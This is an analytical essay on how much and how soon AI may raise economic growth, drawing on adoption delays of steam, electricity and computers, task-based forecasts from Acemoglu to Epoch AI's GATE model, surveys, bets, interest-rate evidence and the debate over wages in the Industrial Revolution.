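Electric motors were good enough to buy long before most factories made full use of them. The first commercial power station opened in 1882, but electricity did not overtake steam as the main source of mechanical power in the United States until 1920, according to Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*

The economic historian Paul David explained this delay in a 1990 paper, *The Dynamo and the Computer*. According to History News Network, one large engine powered a whole steam-driven factory through belts that all ran at the same speed, so owners stacked the work on several floors around it. At first, many owners replaced the engine with an electric motor but kept the belts. The large gains came in the 1920s with "unit drive", which gave each machine its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order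 of the work, often in cheaper single-storey buildings.

Factory owners had good reason to delay switching from steam to electricity. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, from Faster, Please!, quotes David blaming the delay on "the unprofitability of replacing still serviceable manufacturing plants". Suppose an old steam factory costs $80 a day to run, while a new electric one costs $60 a day to run plus $30 a day to pay for the building and machines. The owner has already paid for the steam factory, so keeping it is cheaper until it wears out. A firm that needs a new factory anyway will choose the electric one. New methods therefore spread fastest in growing industries.

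David wanted to explain what is now known as the Solow paradox, after Robert Solow's 1987 remark that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Factories had needed forty years to benefit from electricity, so offices might need a few decades to benefit from computers. The American productivity boom of 1995 to 2004 seemed to confirm this, although the boom soon faded.

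| Technology | Starting point | Large effect on productivity growth | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | Watt's patent, 1769 | From about 1850 | About 80 years |
| Electricity, United States | First power station, 1882 | 1920s | About 40 years |
| Computers, United States | First microprocessor, 1971 | From 1995 | About 25 years |

The length of each delay depends on the starting point. Counting from Newcomen's engine of 1712, Michael Faraday's electric generator of 1831 and the first electronic computers of the 1940s gives delays of roughly 140, 90 and 50 years. The delays get shorter on either count, but three cases are too few to predict the next one.

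### The productivity J-curve

Reorganising a firm takes working time, and national statistics miss most of what that time produces. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson modelled the consequences and named the resulting pattern the productivity J-curve.

Suppose 100 workers make 100 units a year, and their firm assigns ten of them to rebuild its procedures around a new technology. Output falls to 90 units, so measured productivity falls by 10 percent. The ten workers are producing better procedures and trained colleagues, but statisticians do not count these as output. Once the ten return to ordinary work, the new procedures let the firm make 120 units. Measured productivity rises by a third from its low point, although the true improvement is a fifth. On a chart, this dip and climb looks somewhat like the letter J. Syverson applied this reasoning to AI in *AI and Growth*, a Clark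 Center poll of economists. He expected early measurements to understate AI's effect on growth and later ones to overstate it.

The J-curve can explain disappointing productivity figures, but so can a technology that does not work well. To tell the two apart, economists need separate evidence that firms are making these hidden investments, such as the hours staff spend retraining. High share prices are weaker evidence, since investors may value a firm's new procedures or may just be too optimistic.

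### Whether the delays have shortened

Computers affected growth faster than the Solow paradox suggests. Crafts (2001), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, applied the same growth accounting to steam, electricity and computers, and found that computers and communications equipment were already contributing a fairly large amount to growth before 1995. The later working paper puts their contribution in the United States at 0.68 percentage points a year between 1974 and 1990, more than steam ever contributed in Britain. American statisticians adjust generously for quality improvements in computers, which exaggerates the gap between computers and steam by perhaps 0.2 points. Crafts suggests that the real paradox may be why people expected so much of computers.

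Computers raised growth so early partly because they became cheap so quickly. A technology that accounts for only 1 percent of national income still adds half a percentage point to annual growth if firms increase the amount they use by 50 percent a year. Steam power never grew or improved nearly that fast.

AI should have an even shorter adoption delay, because people can use it on the phones, computers and networks they already have. Some firms can also reorganise quickly. At Anthropic, AI came to write most of the approved code within a year and a half. But an AI company is about the easiest place for this, since its staff know the technology well and computers can test much of their work.

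Elsewhere, checking AI's output may use up much of the time saved, which the economist Carl Benedikt Frey calls the "verification tax". Suppose a report used to take a worker ten hours, and AI now drafts it in one. The worker's productivity doubles if checking the draft takes four hours, but doesn't change if checking takes nine. Spreadsheets rarely needed such checks because they did not make up numbers. In *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, Frey (2026) contrasts two experiments. AI made customer support staff about 14 percent more productive, with the largest gains for beginners, but it made experienced programmers about 19 percent slower on their own projects.

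The programmers used tools from early 2025, so that result is weak evidence about current models. Frey's argument applies better to law or medicine, where someone has to take responsibility for each result and mistakes are hard to spot. Checking should take less work as AI becomes more reliable, but firms need a record of that reliability before they can safely check less. Frey also warns that firms which hire fewer junior staff may later run short of people who can check the work.

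### Why Moll and Imas expect single-digit growth

The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that AI capabilities are already exploding, but think growth above 10 percent a year is extremely unlikely in the advanced economies within the next 10 to 15 years. They consider 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline, but stress that the uncertainty is enormous and do not offer it as a forecast. Moll has also bet that US growth will stay below 15 percent a year through 2033.

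They recommend first estimating how much richer people will be in 15 years, then working out the growth rate that implies. If incomes double, which would be a huge change, growth averages 4.7 percent a year. This is a useful check on forecasts of lasting double-digit growth, but a weaker one on forecasts of a short burst, because incomes would also double with three years of 12 percent growth and twelve of 3 percent.

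Moll and Imas agree that standard theory allows explosive growth, but they argue that it would require five conditions that won't all hold in practice.

Automation may not spread quickly across the whole economy. Steam power had barely reached farming a century after Watt, and Acemoglu makes a similar point about AI in the Clark Center poll, saying that applications take time to perfect and then more time for complex organisations to adopt. The best reply is that growth could become very fast long before machines do everything. *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that growth in Epoch AI's simulation model can exceed 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks.

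How fast those tasks are automated matters more than their share. With the elasticity of 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use, automating 30 percent of tasks raises output by up to two-thirds, provided that displaced workers move to other tasks. The full gain would add about 18 percent a year to output if the change took three years, but only about 3.5 percent a year if it took fifteen. How long adoption and reorganisation take could therefore determine whether growth reaches double digits. AI might shorten reorganisation by managing it. EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* (2026) reports that Imas and co-authors distinguish AI competent at single tasks from AI that can coordinate work within a firm.

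Baumol's cost disease would shift spending away from whatever machines make cheap. Although computers are everywhere, American business investment in computer equipment and software peaks at around 4 percent of GDP, according to AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs*. The Cambridge economist Diane Coyle makes the same argument in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026). In the mid-19th century, people had to work three hours to buy an hour of good reading light. By the late 20th century, they had to work less than half a second, and electricity generation is now only about 2 percent of British GDP. Coyle concludes that future growth will come from problems people still want solved, and that AI's share of the economy will shrink as electricity's did.

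But spending takes time to shift towards human services, and growth can be very fast in the meantime. Suppose automated goods and human services each start with half of all spending, the elasticity of substitution between them is one half, and output grows by 30 percent a year for goods and 0.5 percent for services. Total growth starts at about 15 percent and takes about three years to fall below 10 percent. Automated goods can also bring large benefits while taking a small share of spending. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* describes an economy in which machines provide almost everything people value, yet nearly all spending eventually goes to human labour, because people already have as many machine-made goods as they want. Moll and Imas themselves note that GDP may not capture all of AI's benefits.

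Growth requires buyers for the output and firms willing to invest. If automation lowers wages, many households will have less to spend, and firms may see little reason to expand. In the "extreme" scenario in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), growth reaches 15 percent a year by 2030, but workers' share of income drops by a quarter, to 45 percent, and almost a fifth of people in cognitive occupations are out of work. Investment can replace some of the missing consumer demand, and AI companies are already investing heavily. *What Investment Data Implies About the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) puts capital spending by the big technology firms at $380 billion in 2025.

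That is a large sum, but only a little over 1 percent of US GDP. In the self-copying economy described earlier, suppose 5 percent of capital wears out each year. If each unit of yearly output needs three units of capital, growth of 10 percent a year takes investment of 45 percent of output. If it needs only 1.5 units, about what Binder's figures for a fully automated economy imply, 22.5 percent is enough. Whether firms would invest enough therefore depends heavily on how cheap the machines become.

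Cyberattacks that destroy economic value could hold back growth from AI. AI models can now search software continuously for weaknesses and combine the ones they find into an attack. In Krugman (2026), *Azeem Azhar on the Explosion of Hacking and Other AI Issues*, the technology writer Azeem Azhar calls this a new regime. But the same models help defenders find and repair flaws, and losses would have to keep growing as a share of output to hold growth down for long. If attacks destroyed 3 percent of output every year, output would be 3 percent lower than otherwise, but after the first year it would grow just as fast. A catastrophic attack, or enough fear of attacks to stop firms from using AI, would do more damage to growth.

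**Explosive technological progress from automated research.** The estimates for software research do not settle whether automated research would make technological progress keep accelerating. But double-digit growth may not require that acceleration. In Binder's calculations, a fully automated economy could grow by at least 26 percent a year using roughly today's technology. So Moll and Imas probably go too far in saying that all five conditions must hold. If automation were fast and machines were cheap, growth could pass 10 percent without explosive technological progress.

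Economists who doubt that AI will soon raise growth sharply are most convincing on the speed of automation, because historical delays support their case. They suspect that people at AI companies expect too much because those people extrapolate from their own surroundings to the rest of the economy. That is plausible, given how quickly programming has changed, but the economists may also be extrapolating, from 150 years in which no machine could do most kinds of work.

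### What the 2026 figures show

Output per hour in US business outside farming grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), published on December 8. Output grew at the same rate, while hours worked did not change. Single quarters are erratic, however. The first estimate for the same quarter was 3.6 percent, and Newsroom America reported growth of just 1.4 percent for the quarter before.

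| US business outside farming | Productivity growth (% a year) |
|---|---|
| 1947 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.2 |
| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5 |
| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3 |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4 |

Output grew by 2.6 percent over the latest year. Productivity is growing faster than it did in the 2010s, but barely faster than its long-run average. Even if AI caused the whole improvement on the 2010s, it would have added only 0.9 percentage points to productivity growth, and part of the improvement came before firms used AI widely. Frey cites a San Francisco Federal Reserve measure that adjusts for how intensively workers and machines are used. On that measure, productivity grew by only 0.2 percent over a year, compared with a headline rate of 1.8 percent for the last quarter of 2025. This comparison sets a full year against a single quarter and leaves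 out the faster growth of 2026.

Productivity rose 5.0 percent over the year in corporations outside finance but fell 0.1 percent in manufacturing. AI has so far helped more with office work than with factory work, so this is roughly what one would expect if AI were raising productivity. But a difference between sectors in a single year could have many other causes.

The unmeasured investment described by the J-curve could hide some of AI's effect on growth, but probably not a very large effect. For true growth of 5.4 percent to be measured as 2.4 percent, unmeasured investment would have to rise every year by about 3 percent of output. After three years, firms would be putting an extra 9 percent of output into reorganisation and training, which would be hard to miss in their accounts and staffing.

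The current figures are therefore good evidence that AI has not yet caused explosive growth, but poor evidence about the 2030s. British output figures for 1800, three decades after Watt's patent, would have given almost no sign of steam's later effect on growth. Suppose AI added 0.1 percentage points to growth in 2026 and its contribution doubled every year. It would add 0.4 points in 2028, still too little to distinguish from ordinary variation, and 6.4 points in 2032. The productivity figures do not yet show whether AI's contribution is on that path or will stay at 0.1 points.

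## What current forecasts say and what they assume

Forecasts of what AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from about 0.1 to 30 percentage points, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). Many of the forecasters use some version of the task model, so much of the gap between their forecasts comes from the numbers they put into it, such as how many tasks AI can do, how often people use it for them, and how much each use saves.

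### Hulten's theorem and the low estimates

The lowest forecasts are based on a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. When a task becomes cheaper, TFP rises by the task's share of all costs times the percentage by which its cost falls. Suppose bookkeeping makes up 2 percent of an economy's costs and becomes 10 percent cheaper. The economy can produce what it did before with 0.2 percent fewer resources, so it can produce about 0.2 percent more. Firms will also buy more bookkeeping at the lower price, but for a small change this adds almost nothing, because an extra hour of bookkeeping was worth only about what it cost. The forecaster therefore doesn't need to know the elasticity of substitution between tasks.

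Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applies the theorem to AI by multiplying four numbers:

TFP gain over ten years = tasks exposed to AI × share of them where AI pays × saving in labour costs × labour's share of the tasks' costs

0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 ≈ 0.007

The first number comes from a study that found language models could save a lot of time on tasks worth 19.9 percent of GDP. The 23 percent is the share of computer vision tasks in which AI would be cheaper than a worker at current prices, and the 27 percent is an average from two experiments with office workers. The result is a TFP gain of 0.7 percent. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) emphasises that this is the gain for the whole decade, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu then lowers the estimate to less than 0.55 percent because the experiments tested tasks with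 a clear measure of success. He expects AI to learn less well where a good decision depends on context and success is hard to measure, as in diagnosing a patient's cough.

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel get almost ten times as much from the same formula. In *AI and Growth: Where Do We Stand?* (2024), their central estimate is

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 ≈ 0.068

or 0.68 percentage points a year. Their exposure figure is three times Acemoglu's, the share of tasks where AI pays is twice as high, and the saving is one and a half times as large. The 50 percent is easier to defend than Acemoglu's 23 percent, which assumes that AI will be no cheaper in ten years than it was at the start. Aghion and Bunel assume that computing costs fall by 22 percent a year. If costs halved every year, AI would pay in about 80 percent of exposed tasks. The exposure figure of 60 percent is shakier, since it comes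 from a study of the abilities that jobs require, and the two economists have to assume that the exposed work has a similar share of GDP. With the lowest and highest inputs they consider plausible, the answer ranges from 0.07 to 1.24 points.

Economists at the OECD apply the same approach industry by industry. SUERF's *Macroeconomic productivity gains from artificial intelligence in G7 economies* projects that AI will add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points to annual labour productivity growth in countries such as the United States, and 0.2 to 0.8 points in Italy and Japan, which have less of the finance and computing work that AI does well. These gains are large for economies whose labour productivity grew by an average of 0.6 percent a year between 2014 and 2023, according to an OECD figure quoted by Conversable Economist. For the United States, *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*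 (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026) projects up to 0.9 points of annual TFP growth across 65 industries.

None of these calculations could have predicted explosive growth. If AI did every task at no cost, the first three numbers in the formula would all be one, and TFP would rise by 57 percent over ten years, or 4.6 percent a year. Hulten's theorem is accurate for small changes, so it suits a technology that makes a few tasks somewhat cheaper. The calculations also leave out machines that build more machines and AI that does research, the two causes of explosive growth in the models described earlier.

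### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues extend the formula to handle large changes. Their paper, which the Anthropic Institute published in September 2026, divides work into cognitive occupations, such as management, sales and software, and all others, such as construction and driving. In their model, AI affects only the cognitive group, which includes 62 percent of workers, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. The economists choose values for what AI can do by 2030 and calculate the effects on output, wages and jobs.

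| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people's work that AI can help with or do | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work where AI is used | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain from each use | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
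| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Cognitive wages compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |

The economists estimate that in mid-2026 AI affected 14 percent of tasks and people used it for 10 percent of the work in those tasks, or 1.4 percent of all work. In the extreme scenario, the share of all work done with AI reaches 30 percent by the start of 2030, which requires it to double about every nine and a half months. The 14 percent comes from records of how people use Anthropic's model Claude, and the 10 percent is a judgement based on surveys of firms, so even the 1.4 percent starting point is uncertain.

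These starting values cast doubt on Acemoglu's estimate that AI would raise TFP by 0.7 percent over the whole decade. With a labour share of 0.6 and the paper's range for the gain from each use, they imply that AI had already raised TFP by 0.25 to 0.4 percent by mid-2026, between a third and just over half of his total. The modest scenario reaches 0.7 percent by 2030, though his estimate could still turn out right if AI use nearly stopped spreading.

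In the substantial scenario, Hulten's formula gives a TFP gain of 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3 percent, where 0.45 is the fall in costs measured in logarithms. GDP rises more, by 8.3 percent, because automation also makes investment more profitable, and the capital stock ends up 14 percent larger than without AI. This is why TFP forecasts are lower than output forecasts even under the same assumptions about AI.

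Wages diverge because AI does more office work but cannot wire a house. As output grows, the economy needs more electricians, and displaced office workers are slow to retrain. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, little else can make up for the shortage, so electricians' pay rises. This result depends on leaving out robots, which is the main reason Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030.

The least certain assumption shared by all three scenarios is how much more capital investors supply when its return rises. The economists assume that the capital stock grows by 3 percent for every 1 percent rise in the return. Under that assumption, GDP in the extreme scenario is 32 percent higher than without AI, and the average wage is 10 percent higher. If the capital stock grew by only 1 percent, GDP would be 21 percent higher and the average wage 9 percent lower. If investors supplied unlimited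 capital at the usual return, GDP would be 43 percent higher and the average wage 30 percent higher.

Research adds little in any of the scenarios. Research spending is a share of GDP, so in the extreme scenario it is about a third larger by 2030. But the stock of ideas grows by only 1.67 percent a year without AI, and a third more spending adds only about half a percentage point to that rate. Most of the increase in spending also comes after 2027, so by 2030 the stock of ideas is just 0.6 percent larger than it would have been. Even if the larger budget lasted forever, diminishing returns to research would limit the eventual gain to about 10 percent.

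The effect is small partly because of how the economists built the model. New ideas make people more productive but do not improve AI, whose abilities follow a path chosen in advance. The simulation by Davidson and colleagues that reaches a singularity within six years depends on this missing feedback from new ideas to better AI. Korinek and colleagues accept that their research effects are probably too low. The omission may not matter much for GDP over three and a half years, unless AI research speeds up enough that AI improves faster than the model assumes.

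The scenarios have no assigned probabilities, and no one can yet tell from the data which is occurring because they differ little before 2028. To see which one the public's expectations resemble, the economists surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026. They asked when AI would match a skilled professional at eight tasks, how widely people would use it, how much time it would save, whether it would replace workers or help them, and how long a displaced worker would need to find a new kind of job. Fifty-two percent expected AI to be able to run a small online business without employees by 2030. Thirty-nine percent said AI would make a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2030, and 40 percent said it never would.

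When the economists ran each person's answers through the model, the median result was GDP 8.6 percent higher in 2030 and growth of 5.3 percent a year, close to the substantial scenario. The middle half of the growth results ran from 3 to 10 percent. Nobody in the survey gave a growth forecast, so these figures depend on the model as well as the answers. They also cover only the 3,259 people who answered every question, and those who said "not sure" may have different expectations.

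### Epoch AI's GATE model

Epoch AI's simulation, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model (GATE), produces much faster growth. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), describes three linked parts. In the first, investment in chips and research increases the computing power available for AI. The second uses that computing power to determine the share of tasks AI can do. The third calculates total output and how much of it to invest, and the investment goes back into the first part. AI workers therefore multiply as the economy grows, which they cannot do in the Anthropic Institute's model.

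With its standard settings, the model predicted that the world economy would grow by 23 percent in 2027. In the model, growth passes 30 percent a year when AI can do 50 to 70 percent of tasks. Epoch AI calls the 2027 figure extremely unlikely and says the model is meant for general insights, not precise predictions.

Growth is fast in GATE partly because tasks can replace one another more easily than in some other models. Its standard setting corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of about 0.6, compared with 0.5 for Korinek and colleagues and 0.3 for Jones and Tonetti. If AI provided unlimited output in 30 percent of tasks and the displaced workers moved to the others, total output would rise to about 2.5 times its original level with an elasticity of 0.6, but by only two-thirds with 0.3. Spread over five years, the larger gain comes to about 20 percent a year. In the Anthropic Institute's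 extreme scenario, AI also does 30 percent of the work, but GDP rises by only a third, mainly because AI roughly doubles productivity in that work instead of making output unlimited.

Epoch AI added three optional settings to make the model's projections more conservative. In one, AI companies capture only part of the benefit from their research and so invest less. In another, investors think there is a 50 percent chance that AI will never automate more than 30 percent of tasks. The third stops displaced workers from moving to other tasks. With all three turned on, growth is 12 percent a year once AI can do 40 percent of tasks, and it still becomes explosive around full automation.

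Sceptics point out that GATE has no delays in adoption, does not model the robots needed for manual work, and leaves out the market power of AI companies. Some AI researchers instead think it is too cautious, because in the model AI cannot rapidly improve its own software without more chips, and total factor productivity does not grow.

GATE's prediction for investment has already failed. It implies that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output, because workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year and an enormous expense would be justified to automate all their work sooner. The big technology firms actually invested about $380 billion that year. Even with settings for lower profits and investor uncertainty, optimal investment in the model is still 15 percent of world output. Epoch AI considers this some evidence that the world invests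 too little in AI, but accepts that investors may see a problem that the model leaves out. Since growth in the model depends on that investment, its path for 2027 is of little use as a forecast. GATE is more useful for showing what would follow if computing power for AI did expand that quickly.

### What economists expect

Formal models leave out wars, regulation and much else that forecasters can take into account informally. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a survey, run from October 2025 to February 2026, of 69 leading economists, 52 AI experts, 38 forecasters with a record of high accuracy, and 401 members of the public.

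The survey described three levels of AI progress by 2030. On average, the economists gave slow progress a 39 percent chance, moderate progress 47 percent and rapid progress 14 percent. In the moderate case, AI can run laboratories with some supervision and finish coding tasks that take a person five days. In the rapid case, it can manage a company as well as a very good chief executive, and robots can do nearly all housework and factory work faster than people.

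The median economist nevertheless expected US GDP to grow by 2.5 percent a year overall, and by 3.5 percent if progress was rapid. US growth last averaged more than 3.5 percent over a ten-year period from 1992 to 2001. If the overall forecast is roughly an average of the slow, moderate and rapid cases, it implies growth of about 2.3 percent a year with slow or moderate progress. The economists were much less certain about the rapid case, for which their 80 percent range for growth in 2050 ran from 1 to 7 percent.

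Many of their reasons resemble the arguments in the last two sections. They expected some industries to adopt AI late and human labour to remain a bottleneck in others. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, the time it takes to build power stations and data centres, and the lack of any precedent for double-digit growth in a rich country. Some thought that rapid progress could cause social collapse or war, which would lower GDP. Those with the highest forecasts based them mostly on expected scientific breakthroughs.

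Delays in adoption and construction are good reasons to expect ordinary growth in 2030, even if AI is very capable by then. They are less convincing for 2050, because the twenty years from 2030 are about as long as computers took to raise productivity growth. An ageing workforce also matters less if robots can do nearly all factory work. In Binder's calculations, an economy like the one in the rapid case grows by tens of percent a year. The economists may have good reasons to think that politics or resources would prevent this. Such reasons would support a forecast of 3.5 percent better than historical precedent does, because robots this capable would also be unprecedented.

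The survey also closed before much of the progress in 2026, such as the sharp rise in the share of Anthropic's research that AI completes with little supervision. The same economists might now give the rapid case a probability above 14 percent.

### A bet on growth

A forecast with money behind it deserves some extra attention, because people who lose nothing by being wrong may say what their colleagues expect to hear. In August 2026, Moll and Andrew Ho agreed to stake $240,000 against $60,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill and two others, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side wins if US output per person rises at least 15 percent above its previous peak within a year, in any quarter up to the end of 2033. Because the rise is measured from the peak, a recovery from a deep recession does not count. In the extreme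 scenario of Korinek and colleagues, MacAskill's side would win in 2030, since the scenario's growth rate of 15.4 percent is logarithmic and equals an ordinary rise of 16.6 percent.

At these odds, both sides would break even if the chance of such growth were 20 percent. The bet therefore shows only that one side puts the chance above 20 percent and the other puts it below. Even this threshold is approximate, because money is worth less to people who have become much richer. MacAskill's side wins only if growth is very fast, so it has reason to want better odds than its beliefs alone would require.

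Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet* describes a similar bet, with a longer horizon, between Matthew Barnett and Ted Sanders. Barnett wins if world output or world primary energy use rises 30 percent above its previous yearly peak by 2043. Including energy helps because measured GDP might miss much of a boom in physical output.

### What interest rates suggest

Far more money depends on long-term interest rates. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish 2023), three economists argue that these rates should rise if investors expect AI to transform the economy. People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now, and those who expect AI to kill everyone have less reason too. In either case, borrowers must offer more to attract savings. In the standard model, the interest rate after inflation is roughly

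real interest rate = impatience + γ × growth of consumption + yearly risk of extinction

where γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. When γ is one, someone twice as rich values an extra dollar half as much. If impatience is 1 percent and consumption grows by 2 percent a year, the real interest rate is 3 percent. Suppose instead that everyone expects 2 percent growth for twenty years and then 20 percent growth for ten. Average growth over the thirty years is 8 percent, and a thirty-year bond should pay about 9 percent.

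Real interest rates over 30 to 50 years were far below that level when Chow and colleagues first made the argument. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or the markets were badly wrong. A later version of their paper adds data from many countries showing that higher expected growth raises long-term real rates. In a March 2026 interview for the Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations had not shown up in interest rates.

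*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), whose abstract appears on Marginal Revolution, examined US bond yields around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. On average, long-term yields fell and stayed lower for weeks. They should have risen if investors had taken the releases as news of faster growth.

However, low interest rates may be compatible with fast growth. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) presents a model in which people differ and AI can automate most work. In it, growth rises from 2 to 11 percent a year, yet the interest rate on safe assets falls almost to zero, while the extra return on shares over safe assets rises from 6 to over 20 percent. This could happen if the gains went mainly to owners of capital. Workers who feared losing their wages would then buy safe bonds as insurance, which would push interest rates down.

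Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that growth can mean better products as well as more of the same ones. People who expect only more food and clothing have little reason to save for them, but people who expect a cure for ageing to go on sale in 2045 might save a great deal. If many people did, interest rates would fall.

These objections considerably weaken the test. Low interest rates are still good evidence that most investors do not confidently expect a period of fast growth that makes nearly everyone richer. They are much weaker evidence of whether investors expect growth that mainly enriches the owners of machines, or think fast growth is possible but unlikely. The Anthropic Institute's scenarios leave out the link between growth and interest rates. In the extreme scenario, growth rises by 13 percentage points but the return on capital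 rises by less than two. Korinek and colleagues note that including the link could raise the return substantially.

### The forecasts side by side

The table's last column gives the growth each forecast attributes to AI. For the economists' survey and GATE, this is the forecast growth rate minus a normal rate of 2 percent for the United States or 3 percent for the world. The figures for 2030 and for GATE are growth rates at a particular moment, while the others are averages over many years. For example, growth in the extreme scenario averages about 10 percent a year between mid-2026 and 2030.

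| Forecast | Method | Key assumption | Horizon | Added to yearly growth (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Hulten's theorem | AI pays in tasks worth 4.6% of GDP | 10 years | 0.07, TFP |
| Aghion and Bunel | Hulten's theorem | AI pays in tasks worth 30% of GDP | 10 years | 0.68, TFP |
| Filippucci and colleagues | Task gains added up over 65 industries | Largest gains in knowledge-intensive services | 10 years | Up to 0.9, TFP |
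| Forecasting Research Institute, all cases | Survey of economists | Slow adoption and bottlenecks | To 2050 | About 0.5, US output |
| Forecasting Research Institute, rapid progress | Survey of economists | The same limits apply to far more capable AI | To 2050 | About 1.5, US output |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | Task model | AI used for 4% of work | 2030 | 0.4, US output |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | Task model | AI used for 12% of work | 2030 | 3.4, US output |
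| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | Task model | AI used for 30% of work | 2030 | 13.4, US output |
| Epoch AI, cautious settings | GATE simulation | AI can do 40% of tasks | When AI reaches that level | About 9, world output |
| Epoch AI, standard settings | GATE simulation | A quarter of world output goes into AI from 2025 | 2027 | About 20, world output |
| Epoch AI, standard settings | GATE simulation | AI can do 50–70% of tasks | When AI reaches that level | 27 or more, world output |

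## Who gained from the Industrial Revolution

In the Anthropic Institute's fastest scenario for 2030, GDP is a third higher than it would have been without AI, yet office workers earn less. Britain may have experienced a milder and much slower version of this between about 1780 and 1840, when output per worker rose and wages lagged behind. Economists disagree about how large the lag was and what caused it. The cause matters for AI because only some of the possible causes could recur.

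### Engels' pause

In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) estimates that British output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while the average real wage rose by only 12 percent. He named the period after Friedrich Engels, who published a famous account of poverty among English workers in 1845. The gap opened mainly between 1800 and 1830, when output per worker grew by 0.63 percent a year and real wages did not grow at all. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90 percent and real wages by 123 percent.

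Crafts (2020, *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*) recalculated Allen's output figure by the same method, got 39 percent, and compared it with several wage series. One series, from Humphries and Weisdorf (2019, *Unreal wages?*), is based on the pay of workers hired by the year. Yearly income can be calculated from daily wages only if one knows how many days people worked.

| Estimate | Growth, 1780–1840 (%) |
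|---|---|
| Output per worker, Allen | 46 |
| Output per worker, Crafts | 39 |
| Real wages, Feinstein | 12 |
| Real wages, Feinstein's pay data with Allen's prices | 18 |
| Real wages, Humphries and Weisdorf | 35 |
| Real wages, Clark | 46.5 |

By Clark's figures, wages had fully kept up with output by 1840. Clark's and Feinstein's money wages are almost the same, so the disagreement is about prices, especially the price of bread. Clark suspected that bakers were selling worse bread over time, so he inferred the price of good bread from the price of wheat. Allen used recorded prices for a standard loaf of legally defined quality. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), who review the dispute in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, prefer Allen's prices because Clark has no direct evidence that bread got worse. In all three series, real wages were flat until about 1815. From then until 1851, they rose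 by 51 percent in Clark's series, 25 percent in Allen's and 21 percent in Feinstein's.

### The case that the pause is exaggerated

Crafts's more basic objection applies even if Feinstein's wage estimates are right. Economists can compare pay with the prices of what workers buy or with the prices of what they make. Factory goods became much cheaper in this period, but food did not. Suppose a mill's output per worker rises by 50 percent while cloth loses a fifth of its value relative to bread. Each worker's output is then worth only 20 percent more bread. If wages also buy 20 percent more bread, workers get the same share of the mill's revenue as before, although their real wages seem to have fallen far behind output.

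When Crafts measures pay against the prices of what Britain produced, labour's share of national income is 61 percent in 1770, 56 percent in 1800, 59 percent in 1840 and 60 percent in 1860. In Allen's data, it falls to 44 percent by 1860. Allen's own later work gives good support to Crafts's estimates. It used contemporary tables of social classes and their incomes, and put the share at 56.6 percent in both 1798 and 1846.

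In Crafts's figures, capital's share of national income rose from 17 to 31 percent between 1770 and 1860. Almost all of that gain came from landowners' share, which fell from 22 to 8.5 percent. Landowners' income still rose by perhaps 80 percent, because total output grew to about four and a half times its 1770 level. Part of the benefit of better machines also went to foreign buyers of British cloth, as the price of British exports relative to imports fell by 44 percent between 1801 and 1840.

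Between 1770 and 1830, output per worker rose 25 percent and workers' purchasing power rose 14 percent. Crafts concludes that wages grew slowly mainly because productivity did. *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI*, a polemic from the think tank ITIF, uses this finding to dismiss the comparison with AI. The finding undermines the claim that factory owners took nearly all the gains, but it doesn't make the workers' experience look much better, because a 14 percent gain over sixty years is very small.

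### Too little capital

Allen attributes the lag in wages to a shortage of capital. In his model, new technology makes each worker more effective, which raises the demand for machines and buildings just as extra workers would. If a new design lets one spinner tend two machines instead of one, the mill needs twice as many machines to make full use of its spinners. Until it has them, machines are scarce relative to spinners, so most of the gain goes to the machines' owners.

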